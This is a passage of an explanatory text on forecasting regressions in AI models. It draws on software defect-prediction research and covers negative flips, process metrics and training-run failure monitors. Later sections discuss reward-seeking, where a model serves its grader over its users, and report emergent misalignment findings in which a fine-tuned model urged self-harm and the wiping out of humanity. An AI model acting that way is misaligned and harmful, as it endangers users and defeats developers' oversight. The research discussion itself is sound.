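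Suppose a network with two weights is trained on a batch of two messages. The gradient of the loss is (3, 1) for a complaint about a late parcel and (−2, 0) for a thank-you note about a fast one, so the average gradient is (0.5, 0.5). A training step lowers the loss on each message by about the learning rate times the dot product of that message's gradient with the average. The dot products are 2 and −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.2 on the complaint and rises by about 0.1 on the thank-you note. The average loss has fallen, but the network has become worse at recognising the thank-you note. The same formula applies to messages outside the batch, including ones that have nothing to do with parcels.

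*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) tested this explanation on a small network trained on 1,000 pictures of house numbers. One version replaced each training step with the closest one that would not raise the loss on any example. Both versions eventually classified every training picture correctly, but the restricted one lost far fewer correct answers during training.

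The network still got some examples wrong that it had previously got right, because an answer can become wrong even while the loss on that example falls. If the right label's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and a wrong label's rises from 0.35 to 0.45, the loss falls but the network now gives the wrong label.

SZZ, which traces a fault to the last commit that changed the faulty line, is not useful for a model's parameters. A training step usually changes nearly every weight, so SZZ would almost always identify the latest step.

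### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on 1,000 questions and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The update corrects 90 answers and breaks 50. Researchers calculate the rate of these negative flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all questions, which gives 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the questions that the old model got right, which gives 50 in 800, or 6.25%. The difference grows as the old model gets worse. If it had been right on only 200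 questions, the same 50 flips would be 5% by the first definition and 25% by the second.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how many flips to expect. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each model is right on half of those images, replacing one with the other turns a right answer into a wrong one on 5.2% of all images, without improving accuracy.

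Yan and colleagues also compare the flips with the number expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated:

relative flip rate = flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

In the example, unrelated mistakes would produce 0.80 × 0.16 = 12.8% flips, so the relative rate is 5 / 12.8, or 39%. Training can lower this rate. When Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one got right, flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of the images, while the error rate barely changed, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

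### Signals for predicting flips

Sheng and Lu asked whether measurements of the old and new models could show which answers an update had broken. They studied five updates of openly available language models: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so they are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They treated a sixth update, Llama 2 to 3, as a boundary case because the new model was so much stronger than the old one.

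The questions came from six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs, which Sheng and Lu graded by running them. They compared these signals:

| Signal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Confidence, multiple choice | highest probability given to any option |
| Confidence, written answers | average of log p(token) over the answer |
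| Logit margin | highest option score − second-highest score |
| Attention entropy | −log Σ wⱼ², averaged over the last layer's attention heads |
| Output divergence | KL(p_old ‖ p_new), the reverse, or a symmetric version |
| Likelihood drift, old answer | NLL_new(old answer) − NLL_old(old answer) |
| Likelihood drift, new answer | NLL_old(new answer) − NLL_new(new answer) |
| Token divergence | average KL over the 50 likeliest next tokens at each step |
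| Representation drift | 1 − cos(h_old, h_new) |

The first four need only one model. The w's in attention entropy are the weights the model places on earlier parts of the text, so the entropy is high when the model spreads its attention widely.

The other signals compare the two versions. Likelihood drift is the difference between the old and new models' NLL, the average negative log-probability per token, on the same fixed text. If the old model gives the new answer an NLL of 0.9 and the new model gives it 0.4, the likelihood drift is 0.5. Representation drift compares h, the list of numbers in each model's last layer, by the angle between the two lists.

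KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the old model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the new model gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.04. If it gives 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is about 1.17.

Many of these signals could repeat information already in the model's confidence, so Sheng and Lu tested what each one added. They fitted one logistic regression to the new model's confidence alone and another to confidence plus one further signal, then compared their AUROCs on held-out questions. The main test covered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. The table gives the range over the five updates.

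| Benchmark | Previously correct answers that became wrong | AUROC of new model's confidence | Change after adding likelihood drift on the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 25–29% | 0.82 to 0.85 | – |
| GPQA | 29–47% | 0.65 to 0.74 | – |
| GSM8K | 3–24% | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH | 5–55% | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| HumanEval | 10–25% | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
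| MBPP | 10–14% | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

Some flip rates are very high. On MATH, the Mistral update raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, but the updated model got wrong 248 of the 449 questions the old one had answered correctly. On GPQA, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the correct answers that were lost had probably been lucky guesses.

No signal was best in every case. On multiple-choice questions, margin and attention entropy rarely improved on predictions made from confidence alone. Likelihood drift and token divergence helped most often on MATH and the programming tasks, but on some updates they made the predictions worse. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works for multiple choice because the answer is a single decision, whereas a program generated fluently and with high confidence can fail because of one line. HumanEval had only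 10 to 17 flips per update, so its largest gains and losses may be due to chance.

Combining the signals that compare versions rarely beat the best one alone. Nagappan and Ball, by contrast, recommend using all eight of their ratios.

Most of these signals are available only once the new model exists, but the old model's confidence can be measured beforehand. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence predicted which correct answers would become wrong with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On the programming tasks the range was 0.44 to 0.70, so these changes were much harder to predict.

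### When nobody knows which old answers were right

A company running a chatbot usually doesn't know which of the old model's answers were correct. When Sheng and Lu repeated the test on all MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC of the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63.

Low confidence indicates that an answer may be wrong, but most wrong answers are not flips. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 365 of 3,000 answers went from right to wrong, while both models were wrong on about 1,330 others. A signal that perfectly separated the new model's right answers from its wrong ones, but ranked the wrong ones at random, would therefore have an AUROC of only about 0.75 for flips.

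The symmetric version of output divergence did better across all MMLU-Pro questions, at 0.67 to 0.77. It reached 0.94 to 1.00 on questions the old model had answered correctly, but that result is nearly automatic because if the new model picks a different option on a multiple-choice question, its answer must be wrong. A developer with the correct answers could find these errors simply by comparing the two models' choices.

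Sheng and Lu also tried a fallback, in which a system sends the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using a signal that compares versions | Flips repaired using new model's confidence | Accuracy change with the comparing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
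| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing questions at random would repair about 10% of the flips. The fallback also undoes some of the update's improvements, so repairing flips raised accuracy in only one of the three cases. That gain was about three programming problems, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. The company would have to keep the old model running, and the signals that compare versions require both models to process each question.

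### Distance between versions and forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities after further training. If the distance between the old and new versions of a model predicted forgetting, a developer could choose the training run that changed the model least. Sheng and Lu describe conflicting findings on whether it does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found forward KL, the divergence from the old model to the new one, to be a strong and consistent predictor. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found its predictive value limited and inconsistent. Both groups measured overall forgetting after controlled fine-tuning, so neither result shows which correct answers will become wrong after a commercial update.

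Distance doesn't distinguish improvement from damage, which is one reason to doubt it as a general predictor. In the example with four options, the divergence is 1.17 whether the 0.7 moves from the right option to a wrong one or from a wrong option to the right one. Distance should therefore work best when few changes are improvements, as may be true of a model's old abilities when a developer fine-tunes it on one narrow task.

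Sheng and Lu's results on all MMLU-Pro questions fit this explanation. The symmetric divergence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77 on the three updates that changed accuracy by about 2 points or less. It scored 0.72 on the update that raised accuracy by 8.2 points and 0.67 on the one that raised it by 14.2. Five updates are too few to establish the pattern. The choice of distance measure also matters, since representation drift scored only 0.53 to 0.62 on the same questions.

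### Model updates and relevance judgements

Newer models also have negative flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, including Gemini models released as late as September 2026. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. They used two fixed sets of instructions, one asking for a grade directly and the other asking the model to rate how well the passage answered a list of questions.

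With the direct instructions, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with people from 55.8% to 35.6% on one data set and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other. With the list of questions, the same switch raised agreement on both. A forecast for this update would therefore have to account for the instructions as well as the two models.

Yu and colleagues report that the direct instructions lost 28.0% of the older model's correct grades, but that figure must be a share of all grades. The older model was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct grades would lower agreement by at most 16 points, and agreement actually fell by 20 to 22. The direct instructions therefore lost nearly half of the older model's correct grades.

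Smaller updates sometimes broke fewer grades. With the direct instructions, the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash broke 2.3% of the grades, compared with 4.8% for the change from 2.5 to 3.5. This resembles the software finding that less churn brings fewer defects, but version numbers are a crude measure of change, and the 2.3% may include random variation. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times and found almost the same overall agreement each time, but individual grades could still have changed between runs in ways that offset each other.

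### Disagreement among equally good models

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, tried to identify unstable predictions before an update. Many different networks can perform about equally well on the same data. The set of models whose error is within a small margin ε of a chosen baseline is called the Rashomon set:

error of model ≤ error of baseline + ε

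If equally good models give different answers for the same input, the data probably do not determine the answer, and a small change in training might reverse it. A developer can find such inputs by training several models with different random choices and flagging every input on which their answers differ.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested this on census, credit and mortgage records by comparing the flagged predictions with those that changed after an update. The flagged set contained 73% to 91% of the changed predictions when the update altered 5% of the training data, and 44% to 68% when the update doubled the amount of data.

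For a standard network on the census data, the models disagreed on 4.7% of people, and these people were flagged. The small update changed 2.8% of predictions, and 73% of those changes were in the flagged set. In a group of 10,000 people, 470 would be flagged and 280 would have changed predictions, with about 204 in both groups. About 43% of the flagged people would therefore have changed predictions, compared with 2.8% of everyone, and the other 57% would be false alarms. This is a strong result for a forecast that needs no information about the update, although the method predicts any change of answer, including corrections.

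Overall error rates alone give a much weaker forecast. Two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates. It can't be less than the difference between those rates either. For the models with 80% and 84% accuracy, churn could be anywhere from 4% to 36%.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also prove that swapping one randomly trained model for another from the same procedure does not reduce expected churn. Training several copies takes little compute for small networks on tabular data. For a large language model, a developer would probably have to vary only the last stages of training, and these experiments did not test whether that works.

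### Updates that customers cannot see

A company that rents access to a model may not know when the model has changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers can change a model's weights, safety policies or serving software without changing the address that customers send requests to. Customers often cannot obtain the old version or the internal values that many of Sheng and Lu's signals require.

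Chishti and colleagues propose that each customer write its requirements, group its tests by risk, and block an update if any group scores below a set level. For example, a shop might require every order summary to be valid JSON so that other programs can read it, and block a new model that fails this requirement even if it is better on average.

Chishti and colleagues tried the approach with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but structured output changed more. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. They suspect an unannounced change, but random variation between runs could also explain the failure. A developer could check the version history of ordinary code, but a customer of a hosted model would have needed many runs on both days to tell these explanations apart.

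## Process: development history and training runs

Besides churn, a version control system records how often people changed a file, how many people changed it, and who wrote most of it. These process metrics usually predict defects better than measurements of the code itself. The closest equivalent for a neural network is its training log, which records the developers' settings and the loss or reward at each step. The log is often enough to forecast the rest of a smooth loss curve, but it gives little warning that a run is about to fail.

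### History compared with code

In 2008 Moser, Pedrycz and Succi compared 18 process metrics with 31 code metrics on three releases of Eclipse, a program that developers use to write software. The process metrics were better at identifying defective files, but the study covered only one project.

In *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better* (2013), Rahman and Devanbu extended the comparison to 85 releases of 12 Java projects. They described each file with 54 code metrics and 14 process metrics, such as the number of commits, the number of active developers and the share of lines written by the main author. Some process metrics described a file's "neighbours", the files that developers tended to change in the same commits as that file. They trained each model on one release and used it to make predictions for the next.

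Process metrics had a higher AUROC than code metrics with all four kinds of model, and adding code metrics to process metrics did not significantly improve it. Code metrics alone still reached about 0.8, but AUROC doesn't account for some files taking more effort to inspect than others. If reviewers could read only 20% of the lines, ranking files by code metrics did little better than ranking them at random.

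*Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (Majumder, Mody and Menzies, 2020) repeated the comparison on 722,471 commits from 700 Java projects on GitHub. The results strongly favoured process metrics, although Menzies had co-written the 2007 paper that found code metrics useful. The best models based on process metrics had a median recall of 98% and a median AUROC of 0.95, compared with 44% and 0.54 for the best models based on code metrics. Fewer than 1% of the defects were found only by models based on code metrics.

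The way Majumder and colleagues labelled the files probably exaggerates the difference. Their data include each buggy version of a file and the version after the fix, which is labelled clean. A one-line fix hardly changes a file's length or complexity, so code metrics barely distinguish the two versions. The fix changes the file's history more, because it adds a commit and perhaps another developer. A reviewer choosing between different files doesn't face this problem, and code metrics from the same measuring tool scored about 0.8 on that task in the 2013 study.

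*The Repeat Offenders* (2025) points out that process metrics are not available for newly written code. It adds that code metrics have done better in studies of single functions than in some studies of whole files or classes. *Predicting post-release defects with knowledge units (KUs) of programming languages* (2024) mentions an exception in which code metrics were better than process metrics at finding bugs in scripts that set up servers and other infrastructure. Teams that train and serve AI models write many such scripts, so they should check which metrics work on their own code.

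### Why history can carry more information

Rahman and Devanbu attribute much of the difference to how little code metrics change. They found that a code metric's values in successive releases had a rank correlation of around 0.96, so a file that was long and complex in one release was usually long and complex in the next. For process metrics the median was below 0.5.

The location of defects also changes, because developers work on different parts of a program at different times. If a developer replaces a function that copies text safely with one that doesn't check the length, the file's size and complexity stay the same, but its modification date changes and it may have a new active developer.

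A model based on code metrics therefore tends to flag the same files in every release. Some of them get new defects each time, but Rahman and Devanbu found that these files were larger and had fewer defects per line, so reviewers have to read a lot of code to find each defect. Majumder and colleagues checked files that were defective in the earlier releases but clean in the test release. Models based on code metrics still flagged a median of about 80% of them, while models based on process metrics flagged almost none.

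Five of the 14 process metrics in the 2013 study, including the main author's experience and share of the lines, stayed almost the same from one release to the next, even though they describe development history. Models built from those five had a median AUROC of about 0.8, whereas models built from five of the more changeable metrics exceeded 0.9.

Some of that advantage may come from how the study counted changes. The changeable metrics include a file's commits and added lines during a release, and the study labels a file defective if a developer fixed a defect in it during a release. If the metrics and labels cover the same period, each fix adds a commit and some changed lines to the defective file's metrics, so the model could partly be detecting fixes instead of forecasting defects.

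There is also no settled list of the best process metrics. Across the 700 GitHub projects, Majumder and colleagues found that the most useful one was the average number of developers working on a file's neighbours. They got a very different ranking when they used five randomly chosen projects.

### Organisational structure

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested whether the way developers were organized into teams under managers could predict which Windows Vista binaries would fail. Vista had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand developers.

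Nagappan and colleagues' eight measurements are based on the idea that coordination gets harder as more people and groups are involved. Among N engineers there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. In the imaginary company they describe, 32 engineers edited one binary, which gives 496 pairs. They also count engineers who edited the binary and have since left, because the people who take over may not know why the code was written that way.

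Another measurement is how far down the hierarchy the binary's owner sits. The owner is the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits. In the example, one low-level manager's staff made 190 of the 250 edits, or 76%, so that manager is the owner. Seven of the 30 people in that part of the company report to this manager. When one small group makes most of the edits, fewer decisions need agreement between departments. If nobody below a senior executive meets the 75% threshold, it may be unclear who should approve a risky fix.

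A model based on the organisational measurements identified failure-prone binaries with 86.2% precision and 84.0% recall. A model based on churn reached 78.6% precision and 79.9% recall, and one based on code complexity reached 79.3% and 66.0%.

These numbers come from one product at one company. Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues (2015), in *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction*, warn that we can't assume defect predictors generalise until someone replicates them with new data in other organisations. For example, researchers at Microsoft found more defects in Windows binaries that lacked a clear owner, but a replication on open-source software cast doubt on whether the finding holds generally.

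AI developers could calculate the same measurements for their training code and datasets. After the misapplied penalty, for instance, Google could have checked how many teams had edited the reward code and whether the code's main author still worked there. None of the studies discussed here links team, review or ownership records at an AI developer to failures of its models. These records are mostly private, so a company may have done this analysis without publishing it.

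Choosing which units to compare would also be difficult. Windows has thousands of binaries, and different groups of people edit different binaries, so a statistical model can compare them. A company releases only a few large AI models a year, and much the same organisation produces all of them. The company would probably have to compare smaller units, such as datasets, training environments or changes to the reward code, and then work out which of them contributed to each failure.

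### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Before a training run starts, its developers know the settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of data. During the run, the software logs the loss and, in reinforcement learning, often the average reward. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well these records forecast the rest of a run.

Zhao and colleagues collected 682 public training runs of language models: 150 of pretraining, 150 of fine-tuning, 150 of reinforcement learning, and 232 shared by users on Hugging Face. A forecaster receives the first 20% of a run's training curve, along with the settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from its code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the planned run. They tested 11 language models as well as statistical methods.

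Losses and rewards have different scales, so each forecast is compared with a simple alternative, repeating the last observed value:

error ratio = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value

skill = 1 − geometric mean of the error ratios

Suppose the loss keeps falling after the 20% mark, and repeating the last value gives an average error of 0.20. A forecast with an average error of 0.05 has an error ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, and a skill of 0.75. If the same forecaster has an error ratio of 1 on another run, its skill over both runs is 1 − √(0.25 × 1), or 0.5. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast worse than repeating the last value has a negative skill.

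| Type of run | GPT-5.6 Sol | LC-PFN | NCPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Shared on Hugging Face | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.17 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest skill among the language models on pretraining, 0.70. LC-PFN, a neural network that extrapolates curves without any information about the experiment, did as well on pretraining as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The early part of a smooth loss curve seems to contain most of the information needed to extend it.

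NCPL most resembles a defect predictor because it learns from past runs. It had the lowest skill in every row, though it did much better when its training data included runs from the same series of experiments.

Reward curves are noisier, so repeating the last value is a fairly good forecast. Claude Opus 5 had the highest skill on them, 0.43, which fell to 0.33 without the settings, description and code. Models newer than these two were available by the time the results came out and may do better.

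Sparse logs explain much of the poor performance on the Hugging Face runs. These logs had about 7 measurements in each 2% of a run, compared with 59 in the other sets. The best curve fitted in hindsight also matched the sparse logs less closely. Zhao and colleagues reproduced 95% of that gap by removing measurements from the denser logs, at similar noise levels. Runs by individual authors were also harder to fit, but most of this difference disappeared after Zhao and colleagues accounted for properties of the curves. Defect prediction has a similar problem when developers don't record which commits fixed which bugs.

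A run that has not started has no history, just like newly written code. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted loss curves from the runs' settings alone, and its error was 1.32 times that of repeating the value at the 20% mark. After it saw the first 10% of each run, the ratio fell to 0.46. The settings alone were more useful for ranking runs. In a separate set of 100 runs in five groups, the rank correlation between predicted and actual final values was 0.61 to 0.82 within each group. Defect predictors are also mostly used for ranking, so this result is better than the large errors suggest.

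Zhao and colleagues also tested something close to just-in-time prediction. They trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that stopped part of the network from learning after an early point in the run. The change took effect after the 20% of the run that the forecasters saw. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

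But all 36 pairs tested the same change, with different learning rates, schedules and random starts. The result shows that the models could predict the effect of one change, whereas Kamei and colleagues tested their software predictor on more than 250,000 different changes.

### Warning signs before a run fails

Some training runs never recover from a sudden problem. Zhao and colleagues found 358 runs with a recorded failure, such as a collapse in reward, a lasting jump in loss, or infinite or undefined values. They selected 100 of these and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source.

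A monitor estimated the probability of failure from a stretch of the log covering 10% of the planned run. In failed runs, the stretch ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the planned run before the failure, and the monitor used the same stretch of the matched healthy runs. The table gives the AUROC for each of these three gaps.

| Monitor | 2% before | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
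| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Boosted trees, which are decision trees fitted one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones, did about as well as the language models. LC-PFN extended loss curves well but predicted failures no better than guessing. A method that extrapolates curves smoothly may be badly suited to detecting a sudden break.

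With only the settings or the first 10% of the run, GPT-5.6 Sol and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Their AUROCs rose to 0.73 to 0.74 with the most recent 10%.

In practice, a team has to decide during a training run whether to stop it. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by letting monitors check each run up to four times. They set the alarm threshold to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. The boosted trees caught the most failures, 41%, while random alarms at that rate would catch about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%.

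The boosted trees flagged 41 failing runs and 41 healthy ones, for a precision of 50%. A third of the runs in this test failed, and precision would be lower if failures were rarer. If only 50 of 1,000 runs failed, the same monitor would catch about 20 of them and raise about 195 false alarms, for a precision below 10%.

Automatically stopping every flagged run would have wasted more computation than it saved, even in the test. It would have saved an average of 20% of the planned computation on each failing run but lost 17% on each healthy one. With 100 failing and 200 healthy runs, the savings equal 20 full runs and the losses 34. Savings would exceed losses only if more than about 46% of runs failed. A team could reduce the losses by inspecting flagged runs before stopping them, or by saving a copy of the model so it could resume healthy runs.

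Zhao and colleagues excluded from the comparison a monitor that raises an alarm when the KL divergence passes a threshold. In reinforcement learning, this is usually the divergence from the run's starting model. The monitor caught 51% of the failures, but 38 of the 100 runs were labelled as failures because their KL divergence had become too high. For example, if a run counts as failed when its KL divergence reaches 10 and the alarm sounds at 5, the alarm will always come first when the value rises gradually.

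Such an alarm can still help a developer who wants to keep the KL divergence low, but it provides little evidence about whether the log can predict other failures. If the monitor caught all 38 runs with that label, it caught only 13 of the other 62 (21%), about as many as random alarms would catch.

### Small models and instability

A problem may grow inside the network for some time before it appears in the loss. In 2023 Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate in small models and reproduced two instabilities known from large training runs. Methods that prevented these instabilities in large models also worked in the small ones, so researchers could study the problem with much less compute.

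One of the instabilities affects attention, the part of a language model that decides how much weight to give each earlier piece of text. The model calculates a score for each piece and converts the scores s into weights:

weight of piece i = e^sᵢ / Σ e^sⱼ

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores grow tenfold, to 20, 10 and 0, the first piece gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and training can become unstable.

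Wortsman and colleagues measured how the largest attention scores grew with model size and learning rate. From this trend they predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a particular learning rate, and it did when they trained it. These scores were a better basis for a forecast than the loss curve alone because they are involved in causing the failure. The approach depends on knowing which quantity to measure, and it would not predict an instability that occurs only in large models.

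Later monitors use similar information. Zhao and colleagues cite 2026 work by Huang and colleagues and by Bergsma and colleagues on warning of divergence, based on a network's internal activity or on comparisons with reference runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better warnings of failure may come from the training data, the model's outputs, the gradients and saved copies of the model. Collecting these takes more storage and effort than recording a single loss value at each step.

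### Forecasting behaviour from the training process

A training run can finish with a good loss or reward and still produce a model that behaves badly. One possible failure is reward-seeking, in which the model tries to do whatever its grader will reward instead of what its users or developers want. The reward curve may not show this, because such a model will score well.

A developer could test copies of a model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Each copy would be taught that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, and the developer would then check which one the copy does.

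The separation matters because good work usually pleases both the grader and the user, so a correct program doesn't show which of them a coding model was trying to satisfy. If the model has learned that the grader prefers long comments and the user wants none, whether it writes them gives some evidence of its aim.

The amount of reinforcement learning is a process metric, so it could help forecast reward-seeking if later copies sided with the grader more often. But all the copies would share the run's data, settings and any faults in its grading, so the developer would have to test the forecast on new runs. Later copies would probably also be more capable, so they might side with the grader more often only because they were better at applying what the developer had taught them about it.

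The variety of training may also matter, because more varied training with the same amount of computation could favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

To see why this is plausible, suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn a reward and become more common. If the developer splits them equally among 100 environments, that trick has only 100 chances. But the model can still use the strategy of trying to work out what each grader checks in all 10,000 attempts.

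Whether a model will seek reward depends largely on how often the graders reward something other than good work. The variety of environments does not determine this alone, because doing each task properly also works in many environments. A developer forecasting reward-seeking would probably need to measure the faults in the graders as well as the number of environments.

The developer would also need many finished runs with different mixtures of environments, each labelled with a measured rate of reward-seeking. The 682 public runs lack these labels because they record loss and reward rather than what the finished models did. Using small models would reduce the compute needed, as it did for instability, but they may not be capable enough to work out what their grader rewards.

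## Training data as the source of learned behaviour

Training data is a more obvious place to look for the source of a model's behaviour than the training log, which records how a run went but hardly anything about what the model learned to do. Developers who want a model to decline certain requests add examples of polite refusals, much as a programmer would add a condition to a program. Training data, more than training code, is therefore the closest equivalent to source code for learned behaviour. Developers can also read and measure it before training, when a forecast would be most useful.

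Training examples are only partly comparable to lines of code, because each example shows one answer to one prompt rather than giving an instruction. How the model responds to other prompts also depends on the rest of the data, the model's earlier training and the settings of the run.

### Tracing habits to groups of examples

The research institute Ai2 has published the fine-tuning data for its open language model, Tülu 3. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces several of the model's odd habits to particular groups of examples in that data. For instance, the model sometimes answers a question about language with computer code if the question contains formal words such as "elucidate". That word occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of programming exercises. The exercises were meant to improve the model's programming, but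 the model also learned to associate formal vocabulary with requests for code.

The tracing tool works backwards from a failure, as SZZ does. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the training data and ten of every answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". The tool then finds the 1,000 answer descriptions that best match what was wrong with the model's output, and counts the kinds of prompt they came from. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 came from prompts that used formal vocabulary.

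A high count shows only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also tested for causation by changing the data. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the answers correct the mistake. The finished model also denies true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Versions trained on fewer of these corrective examples made false denials less often. Adding examples that confirmed true inventions also reduced false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims about inventors.

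These experiments are good evidence that data can serve as source text, since editing it changed the behaviour. But the fault is hard to locate, because each of the 250 answers was correct and the problem was that too few examples showed the opposite case. SZZ, which traces the lines that a fix changes or removes, would have nothing to trace if the fix only added examples.

The size of a group of examples is also a poor guide to its effect. Only 220 of about 940,000 prompts (0.02%) concern who made Tülu 3, yet the model sometimes generates claims that Ai2 also made other companies' models.

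Anyone could have counted the uses of "elucidate" before training, but they would have needed a reason to count that word. Murray and colleagues sorted the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. Checking each group against just 100 possible habits would mean examining 2.5 million correlations, most of them harmless. They avoided this by starting with known failures, which a forecaster can't do. They traced these failures only to fine-tuning examples, and later reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen what a model learned from them.

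### Data bugs

Other problems in training data are easier to recognise as faults. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, define a data bug as a systematic error in the data pipeline that makes the data incorrect, inconsistent or misleading. They cite an earlier finding that data bugs make up 26% of all bugs in deep learning systems, more than any other category. Typical data bugs include wrong labels, duplicates and missing values, which faults in data-loading code can also produce.

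A team can measure some problems in the data before training. Label noise is the probability η that an example has the wrong label. If a company rechecks 200 of its 5,000 sorted customer messages and finds 20 wrong labels, η is about 0.1, and about 500 of the 5,000 are probably mislabelled. Class imbalance is the ratio between the sizes of two classes. Shah and colleagues consider 60:40 acceptable for software engineering data and 75:25 severe.

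They then trained models for software engineering tasks on data with and without such problems, and compared the gradients and weights. Faulty code data made the gradients unstable, and faulty text data led the models to overfit. They found similar symptoms on six more datasets. For tables of software metrics, the paper reports exploding gradients in its abstract but vanishing gradients in its introduction. All these symptoms appear only after training has started, so they could help someone monitoring a run but not someone deciding whether to start it. Two of the affected datasets are the Qt and OpenStack records used to train defect predictors, so those predictors also have data bugs.

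### Emergent misalignment

Even an accurate list of the flaws in a dataset may not show how the model will fail. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity, all in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Broad misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on narrow data is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with bad advice on various subjects, and even with examples that looked harmless individually.

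A careful reviewer could have found the insecure code in the training data. The reviewer would naturally have predicted that the model would write more insecure code, and a team might have accepted that risk for a model that wouldn't be used to write software. The reviewer would have needed a theory of how the model generalises to foresee the advice about electrocution, and researchers still disagree about how it does. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model already had, while others attribute the behaviour to the intent implied by the data or to the training process itself.

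Domingues and colleagues measured how much the effect varies. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

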